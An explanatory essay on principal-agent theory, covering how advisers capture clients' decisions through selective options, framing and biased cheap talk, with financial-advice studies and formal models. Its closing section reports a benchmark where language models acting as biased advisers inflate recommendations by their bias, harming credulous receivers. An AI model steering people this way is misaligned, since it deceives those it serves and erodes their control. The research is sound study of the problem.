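# How better-informed agents capture the decisions of those they serve

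## Principals, advisers and control without override

People routinely rely on someone who knows more than they do, as patients rely on doctors, shareholders on managers, and governments on expert agencies. Economists call those who rely on others principals and those they rely on agents. Since the 1970s, they have built a large theory around the problem that the agent usually knows things the principal does not and may want something different. Advice is the mildest form of this relation. The adviser informs or recommends, but the principal still decides and so appears to stay in control.

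A client wants to invest €50,000 for her retirement. Her adviser's firm sells forty funds. The adviser shows her three, describes each accurately, answers her questions and leaves her to think it over. She compares them, picks the one with the lowest fees and signs. Nobody pressed her, and she could have walked out. But the adviser would have earned a high commission on any of the three, and the thirty-seven funds he didn't show her included a cheaper one that would have suited her better.

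Something similar happens in American 401(k) plans, workplace retirement accounts in which employees choose investments from a set menu. The company that serves as the plan's trustee often runs its own funds. Pool, Sialm and Stefanescu (2014), in *It Pays to Set the Menu*, found that a poorly performing fund was less likely to be removed from the menu, and more likely to be added to it, if it was affiliated with the trustee. They found no evidence that savers offset this bias through their own choices. The trustees also did not seem to have favorable information about these funds that outsiders lacked, judging by the funds' later performance.

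### Hidden information and hidden action

The principal, here the client, is the party whose goals ought to govern the decision and who has the right to make it. An agent acts or advises for the principal and may have different goals. An adviser is an agent who supplies information or options and leaves the formal choice to the principal. The adviser's bias, written *b* in the models, is the gap between the outcome he favours and the one the principal would favour if she knew what he knows. If a fully informed client would put 40% of her savings into shares and the adviser favours 55%, then *b* is 15 percentage points. Because bias is measured against the informed choice, an adviser who favours 40% has none, even if he persuades a nervous client to go up from 10%.

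In what Ross (1973) called the canonical agency problem, both parties maximise their own expected utility, and the agent chooses an act whose payoff is uncertain. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, sorted such problems into two types. Under hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does, and because luck also affects the result she cannot work it out from the result either. A patient cannot check whether the doctor was as diligent as possible. Under hidden information, the agent has seen something that the principal has not. She may then observe the agent's action perfectly well and still not know whether it was the right one. (The literature often calls the two types moral hazard and adverse selection. Arrow thought these insurance terms really fit only special cases.)

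The client with the three funds faces both problems. She cannot see how hard the adviser searched, and she does not know what he knows about the other thirty-seven funds. The hidden information is probably the bigger problem for her, since she settles the matter herself by signing.

The usual remedy for hidden action is to pay by results. In Arrow's model, the agent takes an action *a*, which affects the outcome *x*, and receives a fee *s(x)*. He chooses the action that maximises the expected value of V[*s(x)*] − W(*a*), where V is the worth of the money to him and W is the burden of the action. The principal, who keeps *x* − *s(x)*, anticipates this choice when setting the fee and must offer enough for the agent to take the job. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot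 see how hard the miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three, and the mine otherwise yields $500. On a fixed wage the miner shirks, and the owner expects $1,000. A $100 bonus for a find induces the miner to work hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

The bonus works because both parties can see the gold. Our client has no such clear measure of the advice she receives. Her fund's return in any one year depends mostly on the market, and to judge the advice she would have to compare that return with those of funds she has never heard of, at the level of risk that was right for her. Arrow describes a contract that removes the incentive problem by setting *s(x)* = *x* − *c*, so that the principal takes a fixed sum *c* and the agent keeps the rest, whether gain or loss. This contract breaks down when the risks are large compared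 with the agent's wealth, and a client who signed it would no longer be investing, since she would be owed the same sum whatever the fund returned.

Monitoring has a similar weakness. Any extra evidence about the agent's conduct can improve a contract, but only if someone can interpret it. Arrow wrote in 1968 that, because the agent is chosen for his specialised knowledge, "the principal can never hope completely to check the agent's performance". Kolt (2026) quotes this line in *Governing AI Agents* and adds the example of an investment adviser whose decision nobody can evaluate when he makes it, because the necessary information or standards may not exist yet.

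Arrow reports the economist Roy Radner's result that a principal who adds up outcomes over many rounds will eventually catch a shirking agent, with little risk of punishing an honest one. But the principal needs to know what good work would have produced on average, and a client who lacks that benchmark can watch for years and learn little. Arrow observed that in practice doctors' fees do not depend on how their patients fare, and much of the pressure to do good work comes from professional ethics and reputation.

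### Five stages of a decision

Splitting a decision into facts, options, evaluation, choice and explanation helps show where an adviser can influence it. Someone gathers the facts and someone draws up the options. The decision-maker weighs the options against her goals, chooses one, and then explains the choice to herself or others. Real decisions return to earlier stages, but the split is good enough for this purpose.

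An adviser can take over every stage of a principal's decision without overriding her, except the choice itself. To take over the choice, he would have to sign in her name.

An adviser influences which facts the client sees by deciding what to look up and what to mention. He also decides which options to list, and the client is unlikely to notice an omission because people rarely miss what they have never heard of. Clients can search for themselves, but this takes time and effort. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, studied convertible bonds sold in cheap and expensive versions that were otherwise identical. Consumers often bought the worse version, and brokers typically earned twice the fee for selling it. Egan's estimates suggest that the difficulty of searching is a serious problem for buyers even without biased brokers, and that it does more harm when brokers have a reason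 to steer the search.

An adviser can influence how a client evaluates her options even when she can see all of them. If the adviser suggests comparing funds by their returns over the past three years and she agrees, there may be little left for her to decide. The adviser often also explains her choice to her afterwards ("you went for the balanced one because you're careful with money"), and she will consider that explanation when she makes her next decision.

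So an adviser can influence four of the five stages while the client keeps formal authority, the right to decide. She may or may not also keep real authority, which is effective control over the decision. The adviser does not need to influence all four stages, since in the opening case the list of options was enough.

### A test for capture

An agent has captured a principal's decisions when outcomes follow the agent's goals even though the principal makes every formal choice. Watching the principal choose will not reveal capture, because a captured client and a well-served one both read the brochures and sign. The two cases differ in what would have happened otherwise.

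To test for capture, we can vary the adviser's goals while holding the principal's fixed, then do the reverse, and see whether the outcome changes in each case. Capture is complete if the outcome changes only with the adviser's goals, and absent if it changes only with the principal's. Most real cases fall between these extremes, so capture is a matter of degree.

If the adviser in the opening case earned the same flat fee whatever the client bought, he would have no reason to hide the cheaper fund. She would probably end up in it, even though her goals had not changed. Suppose instead that he still earns commissions but the client is more cautious. If he showed her the same three funds, her goals would have almost no effect on what she buys. More plausibly, he would show her three bond funds that also pay him well. She would then control how much risk she takes and he would control how much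 she pays, so it would be misleading to describe either of them as simply in charge.

A Spanish investment firm came close to running the first half of this test by accident. It paid its advisers a trailer fee, a share of the monthly management fee that clients pay on a fund. For historical reasons, the share differed between advisers and between funds until January 2018, when the firm set a single share in response to a package of EU rules known as MiFID II. Clients kept their advisers and could buy the same funds, but the reward for selling a given fund changed for some advisers. In *The Effect of Advisors’ Incentives on Clients’ Investments*, Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and colleagues (2020) estimated that a 10% higher trailer fee raised an existing client's holding in that fund by 4.9%. Clients whose advisers' fees stayed the same did not alter their investments, which makes it hard to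 attribute the effect to another event that January.

The details are consistent with advisers influencing clients through information. The response was larger among clients who trusted their advisers more and among those who reported knowing less about finance, and it was about three times as large for new clients. Advisers steered new money towards the funds that paid them better, but money already in the portfolio stayed where it was. Battiston and colleagues model the effect as a shift in what the client expects each fund to earn. The client then builds a portfolio that is sensible given those distorted expectations. In this model, the average client lost between 6% and 9% of her utility before the reform, and the reform removed between a fifth and a half of that loss. In the later version of the study, Battiston and colleagues (2026) also report lower average fees and better diversification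 after the reform.

Evidence on the other half comes from Canada. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017), in *Retail Financial Advice*, found that the identity of a household's adviser explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than a broad set of client attributes, including age, risk tolerance and investment horizon. The working-paper version says that advisers directed clients into similar portfolios whatever their risk preferences or stage of life.

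Advisers differ in their beliefs as well as their goals, so comparing one with another does not establish near-total capture. Beliefs matter a good deal in Canada, where, according to *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021), advisers typically invest their own money just as they advise their clients to. They trade often, chase past returns and prefer expensive funds, and they earn a net return of about −3% a year. An adviser who buys the same bad funds for himself is serving his clients badly, but changing his commission might not change his advice. The Spanish evidence better separates goals from beliefs because only the reward changed.

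### Lying, coercion, help and regulatory capture

An adviser can capture a client's decisions by lying, but he does not need to. The adviser in the opening case told the client nothing false. An adviser may also come to believe in the funds that pay him commission, and he would then pass any test of honesty while still directing the client's money to them.

Coercion works by making refusal worse for the victim, who normally knows that her own preference was overridden. The client with the three funds could refuse all of them without penalty and felt no conflict. Asking for her consent is a reasonable safeguard against threats, but it would not have protected her.

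Helpful influence is harder to tell apart from capture, because it can use the same means. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants in an online experiment choose between two virtual index funds with different fees. For the amount each participant was investing, one fund would pay more whatever the market did, though this was hard to see. An AI chatbot promoted one of the funds, selected at random, but the investor made the decision. The share choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher than among investors without advice when the chatbot promoted that fund, and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the other.

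The lucky investors in the draw got good advice, but they had no more control than the unlucky ones, since a different draw would have sent many of them to the worse fund. So a good outcome is weak evidence that the principal is in charge. Influence is reliably helpful when the advice changes with what the principal wants, which is the second half of the test.

"Regulatory capture" is a narrower term, used when an industry gains control of the agency that regulates it. This is sometimes capture in the broad sense, where the regulator is the principal and relies on the industry for facts. But an industry can also gain control through campaign money or the promise of a later job, which don't require it to know more than the regulator. A regulator is itself an agent when it advises a legislature as an expert, and the legislature then risks losing control.

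Some people hope to keep control of advanced AI by merging with it. A person and an AI might be coupled so closely that decisions come from both, with the AI supplying most of the facts and nearly all of the candidate options, and the person making every final choice. Would the outcomes then follow the person's goals or the AI's?

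## Formal authority and real authority

### Uncertainty absorption

A credit analyst at a bank spends two weeks on a company's accounts, talks to its suppliers and visits its factory. He then tells the loan committee only that the company is "low risk", and the committee approves the loan. The committee could have refused, but it never saw the accounts, and the analyst decided how much bad news a company could have and still be rated low risk.

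In their 1958 book *Organizations*, James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing inferences from a body of evidence and passing on the inferences without the evidence. *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations* (Deimen and Szalay, 2015) quotes their conclusion that "effective discretion" lies largely with whoever draws the inferences, even if somebody else holds the formal right to decide. March and Simon thought people often use uncertainty absorption to gain power, sometimes without being aware of it.

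An organisation can hardly avoid relying on reports that may be slanted, since a committee that read all the accounts itself would not need an analyst. It can try to correct for the slant. *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (Gibbons, 2019) quotes a 1963 book by Richard Cyert and James March, who expected people to slant information to sway decisions and recipients to make an "interpretive adjustment". A committee that knows its analyst likes to see loans approved may read "low risk" as "medium risk". This corrects for his usual slant but does not tell the committee what he saw in this company's accounts.

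### The Aghion-Tirole model

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model how power moves to the agent because of how much each party chooses to learn. A principal and an agent can carry out at most one of three or more projects, which all look alike at first. If they carry out none, both get a payoff of zero.

The principal's favourite project would earn her a profit of *B*. The agent's favourite would give him a private benefit of *v*, such as easier work or better career prospects. (Aghion and Tirole call this benefit *b*, but it is different from the bias.) She can expect a profit of *αB* from his favourite, and he can expect a benefit of *βv* from hers. Both *α* and *β*, which are above 0 and at most 1, measure how well the parties' interests agree. In the simplest version, only two of the projects are worth considering, and *α* and *β* both equal the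 chance that the two parties favour the same one.

Each party decides how hard to investigate. The principal learns every project's payoff with probability *E* and otherwise learns nothing. The agent likewise learns every payoff with probability *e* or learns nothing. Investigating costs the principal *G*(*E*) and the agent *g*(*e*), and these costs rise steeply as *E* and *e* approach one.

The principal has formal authority. If she is informed, she picks her favourite project and has no need of the agent. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Their expected payoffs are therefore:

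Principal: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *G*(*E*)

Agent: *Eβv* + (1 − *E*)*ev* − *g*(*e*)

An uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal even though she knows he picked it for his own reasons. The proposal is worth *αB* to her on average, while doing nothing yields zero. Choosing blindly among the candidates would be worse than doing nothing, because at least one of them would be disastrous for her and she cannot tell which.

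So the agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the principal is informed 20% of the time and the agent 90% of the time, this is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The principal makes her own choice in 20% of cases, and in the other 8% no project goes ahead. She approves every project that does go ahead, but the agent has picked 78% of them. By the test for capture, a change in his goals could alter the outcome in 72% of cases, and a change in hers in only 20%.

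How much this hurts her depends on *α*. If the parties favour the same project 80% of the time, in the simplest version of the model she approves a project worth nothing to her in about one case in seven (0.72 × 0.2).

Her formal authority matters little here. If she gave the agent the right to decide and both investigated as hard as before, the outcome would change only when both were informed and disagreed, which happens in 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 3.6% of cases.

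These figures depend on the assumption that the agent's favourite is never worse for the principal than doing nothing. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, allow it to be worse. A principal who cannot examine proposals must then either approve them all or veto them all, depending on their average value. If a good project earns her 100 and a bad one loses 200, she will approve only if more than two-thirds of the proposals are good. Aghion and Tirole also mention a case where the agent can prove what a project would pay. The principal can then withhold her approval until he rules out the loss-making project. Formal authority can protect her from the worst outcomes, but the agent still chooses among the rest.

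### The cost of closer supervision

The principal could try to regain control by investigating more, but this gives the agent less reason to investigate. What he learns gets him his favourite project only if she is uninformed, so he works until the marginal cost of his effort, *g*′(*e*), equals (1 − *E*)*v*, and he stops sooner when *E* is higher.

Suppose the agent's marginal cost rises in proportion to *e*, so that his initiative is proportional to 1 − *E*. If the principal raises *E* from 0.2 to 0.6, *e* falls from 0.9 to 0.45. With *B* = 100 and *α* = 0.8, her expected profit before the cost of her own effort falls from 20 + 0.72 × 80 = 77.6 to 60 + 0.18 × 80 = 74.4, even though she works harder. It would have risen to 88.8 if the agent had kept working as before. If *α* were only 0.5, the same increase in *E* would raise her profit from 56 to 69, so close supervision makes more sense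 for an agent whose interests are further from hers.

When both parties know in advance what counts as misconduct, closer supervision deters it, as when checking the books more often deters embezzlement. In this model, however, the agent's job is to find something out, and the principal's own research makes the agent's less useful. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) cites three laboratory studies based on the model, in which a worker has to make an effort to become informed. Retaining authority or monitoring closely weakens the worker's incentive to make that effort.

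The agent could also make the principal's investigation easier, for instance by telling her which candidates are not worth a look. Under her formal authority, he gains from this only if *β* is greater than *e*, because he can expect *βv* when she is informed and *ev* when she is not. With *β* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.9, he does better to keep quiet. An agent who held the right to decide would not have this worry, because she could not overrule him and her knowledge would help him whenever he had found nothing. So a principal who keeps the final say may hear less from her agent, and this is more likely the better informed he is.

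### What raises the agent's real authority

Anything that lowers *E* or raises *e* gives the agent more real authority. Overload lowers *E*, since a manager with many subordinates has less time for each one's proposals. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the best size for a firm always leaves the manager overloaded, meaning that the last person hired would lose the firm money if nobody's effort changed. The firm hires that person anyway because a busier manager interferes less, which leads her subordinates to show more initiative. She could not get the same effect by promising to interfere less, because she would have a reason to break the promise.

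Urgency has a similar effect. If a product will be obsolete by a certain date, every day spent checking the proposal costs some profit. The shorter the product's life, the less the principal checks, and if she trusts the agent enough, she signs at once. An agent with a project she would dislike might hold it back until little time is left, although a late proposal could make her suspicious.

Lenient rules can let the agent start a project without approval, leaving the principal to stop it later. Stopping it is expensive, so she does so only when a lot is at stake. A principal may also build a reputation for leaving small matters alone, because this encourages the subordinates she will work with in future. Baker and colleagues argue that all delegation inside a firm rests on promises of this kind, since the boss can always overturn a decision. She keeps her promise as long as the future benefits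 outweigh the loss from letting one bad project through.

Having several superiors often helps the agent too. If ten partners share the profit equally, each has only a tenth of the incentive to investigate, and each may hope that another will do it. If they want different things, the agent may be able to play them off against each other. But having several superiors can also hurt the agent, because partners who distrust one another may each investigate for themselves, and each may have a veto.

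Paying the agent for results also increases his real authority, because he investigates more and the principal sees less need to check. This need not worry her if the bonus outweighs his private benefit, because he will then recommend what she would have chosen. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s. Its headquarters left the mature businesses largely alone under strict budgets and bonuses but stayed closely involved in the high-tech ones, whose results were harder to measure.

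Some of these factors, most clearly overload, would grow if the adviser became much faster and the principal did not. If she can investigate two proposals a day and he sends ten, *E* is 0.2. If he sends a hundred, *E* falls to 0.02, and with *e* still at 0.9, his real authority rises from 0.72 to 0.88. *e* would probably rise as well, because he could learn more in the same time and she would interfere less.

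The principal would feel more urgency if her competitors had equally fast advisers, because each day of checking would set her back further. She would also be tempted to relax the rules and let her adviser start without her approval, since waiting for it would waste much of his speed. But he might have built a great deal by the time she looked, and she would lose more by stopping him.

Reputation could help either party. A fast adviser soon builds a long record and may have more future business to lose by abusing the principal's trust. But she can judge him by that record only if she learns how his past proposals turned out, and a retirement fund's results take just as long to appear however quickly he recommended it. The number of superiors has no obvious connection with speed.

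An outsider would find it hard to tell how far this had gone, even by counting how often the principal overrules the adviser. A low count could mean that the adviser gets whatever he wants, or that he asks only for what she will accept. Aghion and Tirole warn that an agent who expects a refusal may not make the proposal at all.

### When it makes no difference who decides

In the Aghion-Tirole model, an uninformed principal can only accept or reject what the agent proposes. Deimen and Szalay let the principal amend the proposal, and still find conditions under which the informed party gets the decision it prefers, whoever holds formal authority.

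In one example, a carmaker designs one model for Europe and the United States. The American division runs the market study, and the European division decides on the design. Tastes in the two markets are positively correlated, and nobody expects them to differ in any particular direction. Each division cares only about its own customers. Headquarters cares about both groups equally and decides how precisely the study will measure each market.

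The American division uses the whole study to estimate the best design for its own customers. It will share this estimate but not the results behind it, because the European division would use those to design a car for Europe. The European division therefore has to decide how far to trust the estimate, and will discount it if it mainly reflects American tastes.

Headquarters can prevent this by having the study measure European tastes exactly and American tastes with some error. The American division then has to use the European results to estimate what its own customers want. With the right amount of error, its estimate is equally informative about both markets, and the European division has no better option than to accept it.

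If the correlation between the two markets is 0.5, the American division's best estimate is one-third of the sum of the two results. Suppose European buyers want a car 30 cm longer than usual and the American result shows no change. The American division then recommends an extra 10 cm. The European division builds the car 10 cm longer, just as the American division would have done if it had held the right to decide. If the European division had seen the study, it would have added 30 cm. It accepts 10 because 10 is right for Europe on average across all the studies that could have led to that recommendation.

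This result is benign because headquarters chose the information to remove the conflict over the recommendation. It could do so only because the divisions had no expected disagreement to begin with. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's classic model of advice, the adviser always wants to push the decision in the same direction, and the right to decide matters a good deal.

The result also depends on what headquarters wants. In slides for a later version, *Information, Authority, and Communication in Organizations*, Deimen and Szalay (2019) let headquarters put more weight on the adviser's interests than on the decision-maker's. Headquarters still chooses the balanced study if the adviser's weight is moderately above one-half. Above a threshold of at least two-thirds, it provides the information that suits the adviser best. So in the example, the American division gets the decision it wants,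 but headquarters has largely determined what it wants by choosing the study.

Formal authority matters again when the expert chooses what to study. Deimen and Szalay (2019), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, find that an expert who also has the right to decide learns what is best for himself and does it. If he can only advise, the decision-maker discounts advice based on self-serving research. In some cases this leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both of them, and the decision-maker is then better off keeping the right to decide. This only works if she knows, or can work out, what he studied.

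Deimen and Szalay illustrate the power to choose what others examine with a case that Cyert, William Dill and March published in 1958. A medium-large manufacturer was installing an electronic data-processing system and wanted outside consultants. One firm, called Alpha in the study, had made an offer. The company's controller sought a competing offer and picked a second firm, Beta, from a list of candidates. He then asked for a memorandum on the criteria for comparing the two. The staff's final memorandum clearly recommended Beta, and the controller accepted it, saying "It was entirely their decision."

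Beta may have made the better offer, or the staff may have wanted to please the controller. The study describes no explicit manipulation. Deimen and Szalay see the case as consistent with their theory, in which a well-meaning controller should steer the decision this way. But a controller who had favoured Beta from the start could have taken the same steps and said the same thing afterwards.

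## How much a biased adviser reveals

Unlike the carmaker's two divisions, an adviser on commission and his client may disagree in the same direction every time. For example, he may always want her to hold too much in shares, and she may know it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out how much she can still learn from him. Researchers have since applied their model to stock reports, credit ratings and legislative debate.

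The adviser's message in this model is cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not directly lower his payoff, the decision-maker cannot verify it, and it binds nobody.

### Why she cannot trust an exact figure

Suppose the share of the client's savings that ought to go into the stock market is a number between 0 and 1, called the state. The adviser knows the state. The client knows only that every value is equally likely. The adviser sends her a message, and she chooses a share, *a*. She wants *a* to equal the state, he wants it to equal the state plus *b*, and each loses the square of the difference between *a* and the share they wanted. Both know *b*. If *b* is 0.08 and the right share for her is 40%, he would like her to choose 48%.

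If she believed whatever figure he gave, he would say 48%. If she subtracted eight points to correct for this, he would say 56%, and she would end up at 48% again. Any other rule for turning his reports into exact shares has the same flaw, because he can report what he would if the state were eight points higher. So full honesty cannot be part of an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither party would gain by changing alone.

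The client can trust vague messages more than precise ones. An adviser who can only say "low" or "high" cannot exaggerate by eight points. He can only exaggerate by saying "high" when the truth is "low", and that may move the client further above his preferred share than the truth would have left her below it. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the adviser in effect tells the client only which of several intervals contains the state. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and supplied a correct version in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, but the theorem itself was right.

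### How wide the intervals are

A client who learns only that the state lies in an interval does best to choose its midpoint. If two neighbouring intervals meet at *t*, and the lower one has length *L* and the upper one length *M*, she will choose *t* − *L*/2 after hearing the lower message and *t* + *M*/2 after hearing the upper one.

When the state is exactly *t*, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages. If he preferred the upper one, he would also prefer it for states slightly below *t*, and he would misreport them. He wants her to choose *t* + *b*, so this point has to lie halfway between her two choices:

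*t* + *b* = *t* + (*M* − *L*)/4

Hence *M* = *L* + 4*b*. Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias.

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it, which limits how many fit between 0 and 1. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *K*, their lengths add up to *NK* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Since *K* must be positive, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1. With *b* = 0.08, it is 0.96 for three intervals and 1.92 for four, so at most three fit. Dividing the remaining 0.04 by three gives the lowest interval a length of about 0.013, and the other two have lengths of about 0.333 and 0.653.

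The adviser can tell the client that the right proportion to put into shares is below 1.3%, between 1.3% and 34.7%, or above 34.7%, and she will choose 0.7%, 18% or 67.3% respectively. She can believe a low report because he has little reason to give one falsely. He would like to give a high report anyway, so she learns much less from one. She puts 67.3% into shares whether the right figure is 35% or 100%.

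Within an interval of length *L*, her squared error averages *L*²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability *L*. Adding up *L*³/12 over the three intervals gives an expected loss of about 0.026. With no advice, she would always choose 50%, and her expected loss would be 0.083. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 29 percentage points without advice and 16 with it. The remaining error is still twice the size of the disagreement that caused it. Nearly nine-tenths of the expected loss with advice comes from the top interval.

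Even a very small bias destroys a lot of information. A *b* of 0.01 allows only seven intervals, and a *b* of 0.25 or more leaves just one, so the client learns nothing.

These are the best cases, because there is always also an equilibrium in which the adviser talks at random and the client ignores him, and others with every number of intervals up to the maximum. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, note that with these payoffs both parties expect to do best with as many intervals as possible. Crawford and Sobel expected people to settle on that equilibrium partly for this reason.

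### Who pays for the bias

When the client hears the top message, she chooses 67.3%, the average of the states in which the adviser sends it. The same holds for the other two messages. So although he always wants her to hold more in shares, she holds the right amount on average, because the times she buys far too much and the times she buys far too little cancel out.

The adviser does not gain from this either. His expected loss is hers plus *b*², or about 0.033. If he could report the exact state and have her believe it, she would lose nothing and he would lose only 0.0064. She would not believe a promise to do so, because once he knows the state he has a reason to misreport it. (Bayesian persuasion deals with advisers who can commit in advance.) The client would also lose only 0.0064 if she let him choose, which is an argument for delegation.

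By the test for capture, the adviser's goals do affect the outcome. If his bias *b* rises from 0.04 to 0.12, the client's expected loss rises from 0.013 to 0.035. A client who is rational and knows his bias loses because she gets less information from him. But her choices do not move towards what he wants on average, so he makes her decisions worse without capturing them.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) argue in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* that if all investors were rational, a financial firm whose analysts had a stake in its deals would gain by separating research from investment banking, so no regulator would need to require it. In their own model, the case for regulation comes from investors who believe what they hear.

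### Unknown bias and credulous clients

A client often does not know whether, or how much, her adviser is biased. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) studies investors who are unsure about an analyst's incentives. Any such doubt prevents the analyst from fully revealing what he knows, even if he wants to be honest. Under certain conditions he can credibly deliver bad news about a stock, but never good news, because an analyst who wanted to talk the stock up would say the same thing.

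Investors who know how common biased analysts are will be right on average across all analysts. But they will discount the honest ones too much and the biased ones too little, so a biased analyst can push his clients in the direction he wants.

Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find many scenarios in which requiring advisers to disclose their bias leaves both adviser and client worse off, because a heavily biased adviser communicates more precisely when the bias is hidden. Their result assumes that the client reasons correctly about what she has not been told.

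The outcome changes more when clients are credulous. Ottaviani and Squintani's *Naive audience and communication bias* (2006) models a client who takes the adviser's figure literally with probability *q* and is otherwise fully strategic. The adviser cannot tell which kind he is facing. If the state has no upper limit, there is an equilibrium in which he reports the state plus *b*/*q*.

With *b* = 0.08 and *q* = 0.5, the adviser adds 16 points to the right share. A strategic client subtracts 16 and arrives at the right share, which is eight points below the share the adviser prefers. A credulous client ends up 16 points too high, eight points above the adviser's preferred share. The adviser has no reason to inflate the figure further, because he would lose from the credulous client what he gained from the strategic one.

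Averaged over both kinds of client, the outcome is exactly the state plus *b*, which is what the adviser wants. The credulous clients bear the whole loss. The strategic clients do better than in Crawford and Sobel's model because they can work out the exact state. If only a fifth of clients were credulous, the adviser would add 40 points, and each credulous client would be worse off than before.

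A retirement portfolio cannot hold more than 100% in shares, so an adviser runs out of room to inflate his recommendation near that limit. Ottaviani and Squintani find that an adviser facing such a limit gives inflated but exact reports when the true value is low, and only a range when it is high. Teaching credulous clients to be wary shrinks the set of values he reports exactly, so it can reduce the total information he conveys. Reducing his bias expands that set and can increase the information.

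The clients of the Spanish investment firm did not correct for their advisers' bias, since their money followed the trailer fees. They may have been credulous, as the larger response among more trusting clients suggests. They may also not have known that the fees differed between advisers.

### How people play the game

In laboratory versions of this game, people tell more of the truth, and believe more of what they hear, than the theory predicts. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, paid students at UCLA to play it in changing pairs. One student, the adviser, saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to the other, who then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The chooser earned most by matching the secret number, while the adviser earned most if the choice exceeded that number by *d*, which the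 experimenters varied from 0.5 to 4.

The correlation between the secret number and the message fell from 0.92 at the smallest conflict to 0.39 at the largest, which supports the theory's prediction that conflict reduces the information conveyed. But the theory also predicts no communication at the largest conflict (*d* = 4), so both this correlation and the one between message and choice should have been zero there. The correlation between message and choice was 0.54.

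The students who received the advice did not benefit from this extra honesty. With *d* = 4 they averaged 65.8 points a round, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Their advisers averaged 36.9, more than the predicted 29.5. The messages contained information, since the secret number averaged only 3.25 when the message was "5". But many students trusted the messages too much, and there was no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds.

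Cai and Wang could sort about three-quarters of the students into types by how far ahead they reasoned. The simplest advisers told the truth, and the simplest receivers believed them. Slightly more sophisticated advisers expected to be believed, so they named the choice they wanted the receiver to make. Receivers who expected this subtracted *d* from the choice named.

In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found similar excess honesty among Taiwanese subjects. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) review 25 years of such experiments. They see support for the claim that less information gets through as preferences diverge, but little or none for the intervals as a description of how people talk.

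A client also can't count on the extra honesty to last. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two advisers with private biases sent messages at the same time. They exaggerated more over the rounds, and communication broke down.

### Language models as biased advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that puts eight language models in the adviser's role. The researchers gave each model the state to six decimal places, its bias and its goal, and asked for one short message. In some prompts they told the model to maximise its own payoff, and in others they said that accurate and honest communication was important. They logged 39,569 calls and scored how much the messages revealed about the state on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

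| Bias *b* | Maximum number of intervals | Information revealed in theory | Information revealed by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The last column covers only the prompts without a hint about intervals, and it leaves out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required message format too often.

The models generally gave the exact state plus their bias, *b*. At *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of their figures were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling them to be honest rather than to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

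Whether this harms anyone depends on the receiver. Suppose the state is 0.40, *b* is 0.08 and the model reports 0.48. The benchmark's receiver is a statistical procedure fitted to many of the model's earlier messages and the true states. It subtracts 0.08 and arrives at 0.40, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating. A person who took the report at face value would choose 0.48, the choice the model was meant to favor. Her loss would be 0.0064, and any increase in the bias would raise her choice by the same amount.

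So these messages are highly informative but not honest. Adding *b* is the best strategy for an adviser whose clients are all credulous, since *b*/*q* equals *b* when *q* is 1. Cai and Wang's slightly more sophisticated adviser also adds *b*. This does not show that the models were counting on credulity, since they may have taken the prompt as a request to name their preferred action.

The researchers also tested whether the models could produce Crawford and Sobel's intervals. They told each model that an equilibrium divides the states into intervals, and how many there should be. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The other two reasoning models managed 20% to 64%, and the four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The original scoring software missed much of this because it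 read "Interval 7" as the number 7, an error the researchers found by checking the messages themselves.

A model that answers correctly after such a hint may have recalled the formula rather than derived it, since the formula is standard and probably appeared in its training data. As a check, the researchers also asked for an impossible number of intervals. Despite this instruction, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct interval in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2%.

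The models may have avoided intervals because using them would have increased their loss. With *b* = 0.08, a model that simply adds its bias loses 0.0064 against the benchmark's receiver, while one that uses the three intervals loses 0.033. The hint raised the model's own loss in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show what the models would do if being vague reduced their loss.

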